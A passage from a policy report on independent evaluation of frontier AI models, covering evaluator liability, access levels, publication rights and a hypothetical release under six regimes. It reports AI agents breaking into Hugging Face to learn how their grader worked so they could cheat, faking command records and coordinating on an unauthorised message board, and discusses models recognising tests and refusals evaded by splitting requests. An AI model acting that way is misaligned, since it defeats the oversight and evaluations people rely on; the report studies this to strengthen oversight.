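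The FRONTIER Act would protect evaluators from nearly all liability claims after a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting evaluators only if they follow good practice, which is more sensible. An evaluator that honestly misses a flaw should not face ruin, and a developer should not be able to sue over an honest finding. But an evaluator that reports tests it never ran, as auditors in Gujarat apparently did, should be liable to the victims.

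Developers can punish an evaluator without going to court by delaying its access to the next model, withdrawing free computing power or no longer answering its questions. A statute should extend the EU code's ban on retaliation to pre-release evaluations and give the evaluator its own right of access, so that a developer has less to take away. Whistleblower rules should protect the evaluator's staff as well as the developer's.

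Repeat checks should be routine and unannounced. A second team could redo a fifth of the evaluations, rerunning the automated tests on the frozen model and searching for weaknesses independently. A large difference in the automated test results would call for an immediate explanation. For the open-ended search, the regulator would have to compare results over several years before accusing anyone of leniency.

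Finally, a regulator must be able to revoke an evaluator's status. The Transparency Coalition points out that one fraud can destroy an auditor, as Enron's destroyed Arthur Andersen. But that risk did not stop Andersen from signing Enron's accounts, and in Gujarat the threat of losing a certificate had little effect while nobody checked the auditors' readings. Total exclusion is also hard to use in a small field. If only two groups can test for biological risks, excluding one leaves every developer with the other. Fines, an order to repeat the work without pay, and suspension for a single kind of risk would be easier for a regulator to use. California's new law on AI auditors will bar unregistered firms from offering audits, so losing registration there could close a business, and officials may hesitate to deregister one of the few firms able to do the work.

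## What the evaluator must be able to see: evidence from recent investigations and experiments

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows it too little. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave outsiders much deeper access than evaluators usually get, and the resulting reports show where even that access fell short.

### Six days at OpenAI

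OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for the work. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), addresses seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they did.

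OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, with their unedited chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators also questioned nine researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used the board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been given a set of hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to solve by the permitted method. They wanted to trick the program that they thought would grade their work, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Their chains of thought showed that they knew the attack was out of bounds. An evaluator who saw only the agents' actions would have had to guess at the motive.

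The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not repeat the exercises with solvable tasks to see whether the agents still cheated. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to the model either. One researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they took orders from each other, but investigating this was outside the agreed scope. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach and the planned repairs. Readers can learn a good deal about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not whether OpenAI has done enough to prevent another attack.

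OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. It then invited the investigators back twice. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the earlier set, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Each return visit led them to revise their report substantially. If they had stopped after the first two days, their report would have been weaker and based on a sample that OpenAI had selected.

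Some of the evidence was also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record so that it showed one command while they ran another. The fakes the investigators noticed were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. The same model had taken part in the attack. It often accepted the attackers' view of events uncritically, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. An open-weight model from another developer, running on OpenAI's own computers, could have provided a second reading without sending the transcripts elsewhere.

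No law gave the investigators a right to any of this material. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) says that the incident did not even trigger the reporting duty in California's SB 53, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR spent from August 12 to October 29 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this estimate.

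Access to unreleased models raised the estimate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR got 1.9 on the company's own index of test scores because it could include newer models, three of which had finished training between July and October. Access to data also kept METR from relying too heavily on staff estimates. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

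The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so outside experts cannot help settle the question.

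Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a poor one to keep it from a regulator or a second evaluator, who could check METR's reasoning in confidence.

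METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An evaluator limited to the public version would have had much less reason to question whether they had crossed it.

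### Can more data replace deeper access?

A developer that refuses to show a model's internal activity may offer more queries or more computing power instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho, of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, tested when these make up for the missing access. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to perform three audit tasks. They varied how much of the audited model the probe had access to, how many queries it could use, and how large the probe was.

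| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most | Could other resources replace access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe | Mostly |
| Detect a developer that passes off the answer to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | Seeing internal activity | No, if the auditor saw only the final answer |
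| Detect lies in a chatbot's replies | Four open-weight language models | Seeing one internal layer | Partly |

In the fairness task, the outputs already contain what the auditor wants to measure. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Auditors of New York's hiring tools ask a similar question, so they may have little need to see inside the tools.

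The researchers scored the other two tasks by how well a probe separated honest answers from dishonest ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At detecting substituted answers, a probe given only the model's final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and access to the model's internal layers added about 0.11 more, bringing the average to only about 0.69. A developer that secretly sent an evaluator's questions to a safer model would be substituting answers on a larger scale, and an evaluator that saw only the answers might have no way to notice.

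In lie detection, data and access could substitute for each other more easily. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers, probes scored 0.90 on average. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer they scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer they scored 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing except with Mistral's model, where more data could also make up for the missing layers. A law that required the same access for every model could therefore require too much for one and too little for another.

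The high scores did not carry over to new kinds of lies. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on lies like those they had trained on and 0.67 on others. For some kinds of lies, deeper access made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to their training examples. An evaluator that reports 99% accuracy for its lie detector should have to show that it works on kinds of lies that were not in its training data.

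These experiments cannot settle how much access the law should require. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers that take five numbers as input, and none tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But they show that the access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues also note that other audit methods might get more from the same resources than their probes did.

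In a 2025 exercise that came closer to a real evaluation, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, with only API access, did not. This suggests that API access may be inadequate for detecting a hidden objective, though one unsuccessful team is weak evidence. The exercise also cannot show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

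### Access levels and assurance levels

To clarify what counts as "appropriate" access under the EU's code of practice, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Access level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's inputs and outputs, and minimal information about it | A minor update or a model that poses little risk |
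| AL2 | Some internal data, such as word probabilities, and substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to internal activity, the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

At AL1, finding a dangerous ability is much more informative than failing to find one. If a tester gets working instructions for a nerve agent by typing questions, the model is clearly dangerous. If the tester fails, the model may be harmless, or it may have filters that stopped the tester but that a determined attacker could get past. AL2 can reduce this uncertainty because evaluators know more about the model's training and in-house tests and can measure its answers more precisely. AL3 lets them retrain the model to bring out abilities it does not show in ordinary use.

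Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match three standards that the Code accepts as appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. If they are right, a developer could offer AL1 for a new flagship model and argue that it had followed best practice. A statute should therefore name the level required for each kind of release. Their reasoning implies that a law making release depend on an evaluation would need to require AL3, at least for the most capable models.

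How far anyone can trust an audit's conclusions depends on more than access. In their report for AVERI, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI assurance levels" to describe this degree of trust. At the lowest, a time-limited audit supports conclusions about particular systems. At the next, auditors use more non-public information and examine the company as a whole more closely, so they can support broader claims about how the developer manages risk. The highest would involve continuous checks that hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

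An evaluator with full access to a model for only three days could provide little assurance, because it would not have time to check what the developer told it. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. The OpenAI investigation was more rigorous in one respect, because the investigators themselves traced messages back to transcripts, but they relied on OpenAI to extract the data.

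### When a model suspects a test

A tester wants to know how a model will behave in real use. If the model recognises the test, it may behave better than usual or hide an ability, and the good result will be weak evidence of how it behaves outside the test.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 200 tests of whether it will sabotage its user's work. The testers could be about 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 1.5% of similar cases. Now suppose that in 150 of the tests, the model's chain of thought mentions that it might be in a test. Only the other 50 are good evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and with so few tests the limit rises to about 6%. An evaluator who could not read the chain of thought would not know to exclude the 150 tests and would report the 1.5% limit.

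The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were doing exercises and thought hard about how their work would be graded. They read the research paper behind the exercises and concluded, wrongly, that a program would check their transcripts for cheating. At least 20% of those studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. Wijk and colleagues learned this by reading the agents' reasoning. The agents seemed uninterested in falsifying that reasoning, but evaluators cannot count on future models to be as open, especially if developers train models to stop mentioning tests.

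Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can also look for activity that occurs when the model identifies a situation as a possible test, suppress it and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that some misbehaviour became more common. The method may disturb other internal processes, so a change in behaviour justifies further investigation but does not measure what the model would do in real use.

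Records of ordinary use also help because nobody designed those situations as tests. An evaluator could compare how often a model deceives its users in tests and in real work at the company. A large gap would suggest that the tests were unrealistic or that the model had recognised them as tests. Developers can remove customers' personal details before sharing the records, or limit the comparison to their own staff's use of the model.

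### Why developers limit access

Theft is the most serious concern, since anyone who copied a frontier model's weights could run it without safeguards. Evaluators are plausible targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost no sensitive information in either incident but considers both near misses.

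The best answer to this concern is to keep the weights on the developer's computers and let evaluators study internal activity, and even retrain the model, through a restricted interface. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and on-site rooms for reading sensitive documents. Cryptographic tools could eventually let evaluators run tests without seeing the model's secrets, but these tools are still inefficient for large computations.

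Trade secrets are harder to protect because an evaluator can carry them away in memory. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and parts of its design. An evaluator that works for several developers may pass on a technique without meaning to. Confidentiality agreements help, and a developer can withhold what an evaluator does not need. Someone who studies the pace of AI research has reason to know how a company made its training faster, but a biologist who tests whether a model can help grow a virus does not, so no single list of protected secrets will suit every evaluation.

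Outside evaluations also take up employees' time. Engineers must set up secure access, and researchers must explain what the data mean. OpenAI's staff did this while they were still investigating the incident themselves. Charnock and colleagues recommend that one member of staff coordinate each evaluation and that the two sides use standard terms instead of negotiating new ones each time. A statute requiring evaluation could supply those terms, which might save developers some of the time they now spend on each agreement.

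### Who decides what evaluators may publish

On October 14, 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication and disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced new terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They still could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

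Under those terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question the redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

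SecureBio is in the lowest tier, although it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Caution about publishing such details is sensible, but Anthropic could remove a dangerous passage without having the power to block the entire review. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights afterwards, but a critical review might make it less willing to do so, which puts SecureBio in an awkward position.

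A developer's veto over publication can affect a review even if the developer never uses it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But an evaluator who knows about a veto may soften a criticism before the developer sees it, and readers would have no way to detect the change.

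Readers may be unable to check an evaluator's findings even when the developer has no veto. METR's November assessment was published with its main conclusions intact but without most of its best evidence. That project began before the new arrangement and gave Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information, so narrower terms might have left more of the evidence in. OpenAI had a similar right over the Hugging Face investigation but used it much less. One important gap remained, about how OpenAI had trained and used its research model, and the investigators could describe it.

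An evaluator that has seen the hidden text can also judge whether a redaction was fair. In March 2026, METR (2026) commented on all five redactions in an Anthropic report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It thought Anthropic had mislabelled one commercial secret as intellectual property, but that disclosing the five passages would not have greatly improved the public's understanding of the risk. Readers can reasonably rely on such a judgment when a few paragraphs are missing, but less reasonably when most of the important evidence is.

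### Access terms for a statute

The right of access should cover every version of a frontier model, including prototypes and models that the developer uses only internally. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model in the attack as a research prototype not intended for release, so a right limited to models planned for release would not have covered it. After a serious incident, the developer should have to keep a working copy of each model involved and let investigators run it. This kind of access is practical for large companies, since four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with unedited chains of thought, in early 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

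Evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards, to measure its abilities, and a version with the safeguards that users will face. The version without safeguards should stay on the developer's systems, with every request logged. For AL3 evaluations, the law should expressly mention internal activity and retraining, because a general word such as "systems" in the FRONTIER Act could lead to disputes over whether it covers them.

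A right to documents should cover unredacted safety frameworks and risk reports, the results of in-house tests, and the data behind them. Written claims can be weaker than they look. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a flawed survey of how people used the model. Evaluators should also be able to write their own searches of a developer's records. The developer could run the searches and remove customers' details, but should not choose the sample.

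Staff should be free to speak to evaluators in private. An engineer may know that a safety test was rushed but hesitate to say so in front of a manager. The evaluator should choose whom to interview, and the law should protect employees from retaliation for honest answers. The Illinois Act does not guarantee auditors any interviews.

For a new flagship model, the law could adopt the EU code's 20 business days as a minimum. The period should start when the evaluator's access works. Some outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. One METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of publications. The law could set a shorter minimum for minor updates and extend it if early tests found something alarming.

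Computing power can be as important as time. The investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing power in six days, and OpenAI raised their usage limits when they asked for more to get through the transcripts. At the same rate, a 20-day evaluation would use about $1.3 million, which few small evaluators could afford. The regulator should fix the amount that the developer must supply, so that the developer cannot slow an unwelcome evaluation by cutting the evaluator's allowance.

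The evaluator should have a right to publish its report within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days after giving the developer a draft. The developer could correct errors and ask for redactions on grounds listed in the law, such as trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker, but it should have no veto over conclusions. The regulator should receive the full report at the same time as the developer and be able to restore a passage if the reason for redacting it is weak. A second evaluator could examine the redacted evidence under the same duty of confidentiality.

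Every report should also list each request that the developer refused or only partly met, with the developer's reason and the conclusions that the refusal affected. This would go further than the FRONTIER Act, and evaluators would not have to decide which refusals were material. If the developer had no good reason to refuse, the regulator could order access or impose a fine. If an evaluator asked for the model without safeguards and received only the public version, the evaluator should state in its report that it could not establish what the model can do, even if no test found a problem.

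## One model release under each route

Evaluators who start too late cannot prevent harm, even if they are independent and have full access. A hypothetical release shows how much the timing of evaluation differs between regimes.

Suppose an American developer has taken in $8 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over the past 36 months, with $4 billion of the revenue coming in 2027. It trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations in its own data centres. Its staff start using the model in March 2028, and it goes on sale on June 5 in Illinois, the EU and, unusually for an American company, mainland China.

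The model refuses direct questions about growing dangerous viruses, but it will help a user who spreads the request over several innocent-looking conversations. The developer has missed this weakness, which a competent outside team would find within two weeks.

### The six regimes compared

The table assumes that both bills took full effect before 2028. It also includes an invented compute condition that lets suppliers sell or rent out chips above a set amount of computing power only to customers who hold a certificate from a government-licensed evaluator.

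| Regime and status | When an outside evaluation must happen | Who evaluates | What they may see | Who learns of the weakness | Can officials stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act (law) | Later | An auditor the developer hires | Documents; access to the model is unclear | Probably no one | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Later, though it may happen sooner | A licensed organisation (IVO) the developer hires | Records, staff and "systems"; weights are unclear | The Commerce Department and the developer, at the same time | Yes, if the risk is imminent |
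| EU AI Act (law) with its code (voluntary) | Before June, with exceptions | Testers the developer appoints | A version with few safeguards, and internal activity where appropriate | The developer, then the AI Office | Yes, in urgent cases or after a breach |
| China's filing rules (law) | Before June | The regulator reviews tests by the developer or a firm it hires | Test results; officials may also test the model | Perhaps no one | Yes, within mainland China |
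| S. 2938 (bill) | No deadline, but the developer must take part before June | The Energy Department, with outsiders where feasible | Weights, code and training data on request | The department and the developer | Only if the developer fails to cooperate |
| Compute condition (invented) | When the developer next needs chips | A government-licensed evaluator | Full access, if the law grants it | The regulator and the developer | No, if it already has enough chips |

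None of the six regimes requires an outside evaluation to be finished before staff start using the model in March. S. 2938 comes closest, because the duty to take part begins with the training run and the Energy Secretary could ask for the weights in February. But testing could still be under way when the model goes on sale.

In Illinois, the developer might hire its auditor in October 2028, receive the report in January and publish it in February 2029, eight months after the release. The auditor might criticise the developer for skipping a safety review but would have no duty to test the model. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its own assessments of internal risks, which can include only the weaknesses it has found.

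The FRONTIER Act's entry depends on an assumption that the bill's timetable rules out. Even if Congress passed the bill at the end of January 2027 and the first IVO received its licence on the day the licensing rules were due, the developer would have until late July 2028, seven weeks after the release, to hire an IVO. In June 2028 the developer would have only a compliance auditor, although the Secretary of Commerce could already issue emergency orders.

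Once the IVO system was running, officials not listed in the table would also learn of the weakness. The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives lets state attorneys general opt in to receive IVOs' reports and their warnings of imminent danger. One clause appears to give them the full reports, while another mentions only redacted copies. Either way, the Illinois attorney general could learn more about this model under the federal bill than under the state's own Act.

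The EU's rules are the most likely to reveal the weakness before the model's release. Testers who began on May 8 and worked for 20 business days would finish on June 2, the Friday before the release. That would leave the developer only a weekend to repair its safeguards, so a careful company would start the tests in April. A less careful one could judge the risk acceptable and release the model anyway. If it used the code's allowance for late reports, the AI Office might not see the testers' findings until June 26.

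China's regulator can stop the release most simply, by withholding the filing. But the required tests don't have to cover growing viruses, so the model could pass them and still have the weakness.

The compute condition fails here because the developer owns its data centres. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would occupy about 158,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months at 40% of peak speed. If the developer installed those chips before the condition took effect, it could train and sell the model without a certificate.

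Suppose instead that the developer's own staff discover the weakness in July. Neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act clearly requires them to report it, because a weakness in a model's safeguards is not by itself a "critical safety incident". The EU code handles this better because it requires the developer to repeat its safety assessment if a discovery undermines the earlier one.

### Checking the table against published comparisons

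*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine American and international frameworks as they stood in June 2026. It supports the table's main entries for Illinois and the EU, describing the Illinois audit as a "hard obligation" and the EU code's outside testing as mandatory with two exceptions. It also reports that companies thought the testing rule went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework".

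CSIS says developers have 15 days to report most incidents, but the Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed gives them 72 hours. CSIS also warns that evaluators could face penalties, but the Act's penalty clauses do not cover auditors. The second difference matters more here because an auditor who carelessly audited the invented developer would face no fine under the Act.

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington non-profit, correctly gives 72 hours for Illinois. Its federal comparison uses the June 2026 discussion draft, which would have required every large frontier developer to retain an IVO. The July bill requires this only of very large developers. The invented company would need an IVO under both versions, but a somewhat smaller one would need one only under the draft.

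Neither comparison covers China's filing rules or S. 2938, so those entries rest on the Chinese measures and the Senate bill themselves.

No American state in the CSIS comparison can stop this release. CSIS notes that an early version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release high-risk models, but legislators removed the ban. It also writes that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to hold back its Mythos model in April 2026. The Commerce Department's export order two months later makes that less certain, and officials might try a similar order against the invented developer.

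### Changing one fact at a time

Each column below changes one fact about the release and leaves the others as they were.

| Regime | Smaller developer | Open weights | Rented compute | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Audit duty ends | Still applies | No change | Still applies |
| FRONTIER Act | Only incident reports, a release report and emergency orders remain | Still applies, but no order can recall copies | No change | Still applies |
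| EU AI Act and code | Still applies | Still applies, but no order can recall copies | No change | Probably stops applying |
| China's filing rules | Still applies | Stops applying if there is no public service in China | No change | Stops applying |
| S. 2938 | Still applies | Still applies | No change | Testing duty remains, but the release ban has no effect |
| Compute condition | No change | Does not cover small users of downloaded copies | Applies in full | No change |

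**A smaller developer.** Suppose the company has taken in $300 million and spent $900 million over the 36 months. It could still afford the same model, whose training run would cost about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. Its revenue is too low for an Illinois audit, and its spending is just below the $1 billion at which the FRONTIER Act's audits begin, so neither would require anyone outside the company to look for the weakness, though it is as dangerous as before. S. 2938 would, because it has no revenue or spending threshold.

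A company with $2 billion in revenue and $3 billion in spending would need a compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act but no IVO, so no outsider would have to judge its safeguards.

**Open weights.** If the developer publishes the weights on June 5, a repair in July won't help, which favours the EU's approach of testing before release. The FRONTIER Act could still help if the developer sells access in June and plans to publish the weights in September. It treats publication as a substantial modification, so the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order a new assessment first. An emergency order can also apply to a single channel, so the Secretary could block publication while customers continued to use the model online.

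If the developer rented its compute, the compute condition would go from the weakest regime in the table to the one that applies earliest. The developer would need a certificate for its safety plan before training began, and another for the finished model before its own staff began using it at scale in March. Evaluators would therefore have to test the model before anyone relied on it, and the cloud provider could not supply enough chips for the June release without the evaluators' certificate.

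The existing US rule on remote access to chips would not have this effect, because it mainly concerns customers based in China and other listed countries. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but Morrison Foerster notes that qualifying users headquartered in the United States are excluded. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule covers computing power that a customer obtains through an intermediary. This feature is worth copying, because without a similar clause the invented developer could avoid the certificate by renting through another company.

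**Internal use only.** If the developer never sells the model, China's rules don't apply, and the EU's probably don't either. The FRONTIER Act is the strongest regime in this case, because IVOs must assess internal use and the Secretary can suspend that use. Illinois auditors would still check whether the developer followed its own rules for internal use. CSIS argues that approval before release addresses only one moment in a model's existence. Such a requirement would never apply to an unreleased model.

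### Audits with emergency orders

During the FRONTIER Act's first years, the government could halt a dangerous model but would rely on compliance auditors and incident reports to learn of one. This would do little about the hypothetical release. Even with a duty to report imminent danger, an auditor who examined records without testing the model would find nothing about a weakness the developer had missed, and so would have no reason to alert the Secretary.

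The emergency power becomes useful when an IVO tests models. If an IVO discovers the weakness on June 19, two weeks after the release, and concludes that the danger is imminent, it must tell the Secretary by June 22, and an order could take effect on June 23. The order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe the repair, if one is possible. If the developer fixes its safeguards and applies to lift the order on June 30, the Secretary must decide by July 14.

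The developer would have lost three weeks of sales, or $105 million if the model brought in $5 million a day. That gives the developer a good reason to invite the IVO to test the model before June, though the bill does not require this. The Secretary could also reduce the loss with a narrower order, such as one blocking only biological questions until the repair was ready.

Under the bill, an emergency order would be the only way for federal officials to limit a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken for that reason. This would protect companies from another sudden export order, unless officials gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign militaries.

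If Congress let state audit laws continue, a state could act as a second enforcer. Under the Illinois Act, a developer could choose to comply through a federal law that the state had designated as equivalent. The developer could then have one audit instead of two, but a breach of the federal law would also violate the Illinois Act, and the Illinois attorney general could sue.

### Licensed evaluators with government assignment

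A licence sets a minimum standard for evaluators but does not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one that meets it. Suppose a model has a weakness that appears only when a request is spread over several conversations. Three IVOs are qualified to test the model for biological risks. Two would try spreading a request this way, and the third would ask only single questions. If the developer picks the third, the weakness goes unnoticed. If the government assigns an IVO at random, the chance of finding it is about 67%. If a second IVO also repeats a fifth of all evaluations, the chance rises to about 73%.

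Stricter licensing would work better in this case. Applicants must describe their methods, so the Under Secretary could refuse a licence to an organisation that planned to ask only single questions. The developer would then choose between the two remaining IVOs, either of which would find the weakness. Assignment is more useful against faults that a written plan does not reveal, such as a team stopping its search when it thinks its client would prefer a clean report.

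The FRONTIER Act may already allow a limited form of assignment. The Under Secretary can require "a licensed IVO" to prepare an extra report, for example to reproduce earlier findings, and the text does not require this to be the IVO the developer hired. The developer's duty to give access also refers to "an IVO". An Under Secretary could therefore try to send a second organisation to check the first, though the bill does not specify who would pay it. Congress could clarify this by adding a sentence or two.

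Neither licensing nor assignment changes when the evaluation happens. An excellent IVO chosen by lot could still deliver its first report in July. To protect the public in June, Congress would also have to require an evaluation before each major release, as the EU code does.

### Compute conditions as a means of enforcement

A compute condition could also enforce an evaluation duty that another law creates. Suppose the developer rents its 158,000 chips and refuses to let evaluators in. Most violations of the FRONTIER Act carry a maximum fine of $1 million a day. If the cloud provider had to pause the training run, the idle chips would cost the developer about $7.6 million a day at $2 an hour each, and the pause would delay its next model.

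This would put much less pressure on a developer that already owns enough chips. For such a company, Congress would do better to raise the fine for refusing an evaluation.

A compute condition could also conflict with the FRONTIER Act. A regulator could probably withhold chips from a developer for skipping its evaluation, because that ground is separate from imminent danger. But if evaluators found the virus weakness and the regulator suspended the certificate because of an imminent risk, the developer could argue that this required an emergency order. The compute law would have to refer expressly to the Act's emergency section to avoid this.

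Enforcement also depends on agencies agreeing to act. WilmerHale sees signs of a split within the government over whether to issue even the November rule on remote access. A law that lets officials withhold computing power should therefore specify which agency is responsible and when it must act.

### Demands on evaluators and on the state

The FRONTIER Act requires the most judgement from the evaluator. An IVO that found the virus weakness would have to estimate how many people might discover the trick and be able to carry out the instructions, then weigh that danger against all the model's benefits. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for leaving this assessment to licensed organisations instead of writing technical standards into law.

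EU testers have an easier task, because they report what the model can do and leave the developer to decide what risk is acceptable. An Illinois auditor needs judgement mainly to decide which broken promises are serious. Evaluators in China have the least discretion because the pass marks are fixed, but this approach misses dangers that are not on the list.

S. 2938 would require the most work from the government. The U.S. Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a classified testing programme, and the bill as introduced authorises no money for it. If testing for each of the EU code's four kinds of risk took ten specialists 20 working days, one model would take 800 person-days. For 28 models a year, the department would need about 100 full-time specialists, not counting security staff or people to check the results. The FRONTIER Act would leave that work to private organisations, though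 the Commerce Department would still need enough experts to tell a good IVO from a bad one.

A compute condition would add a register of large data centres, and inspectors to check which models they run. Private evaluators could do the testing. If CAISI did it instead, the government would need about as many specialists as under S. 2938, plus the inspectors.
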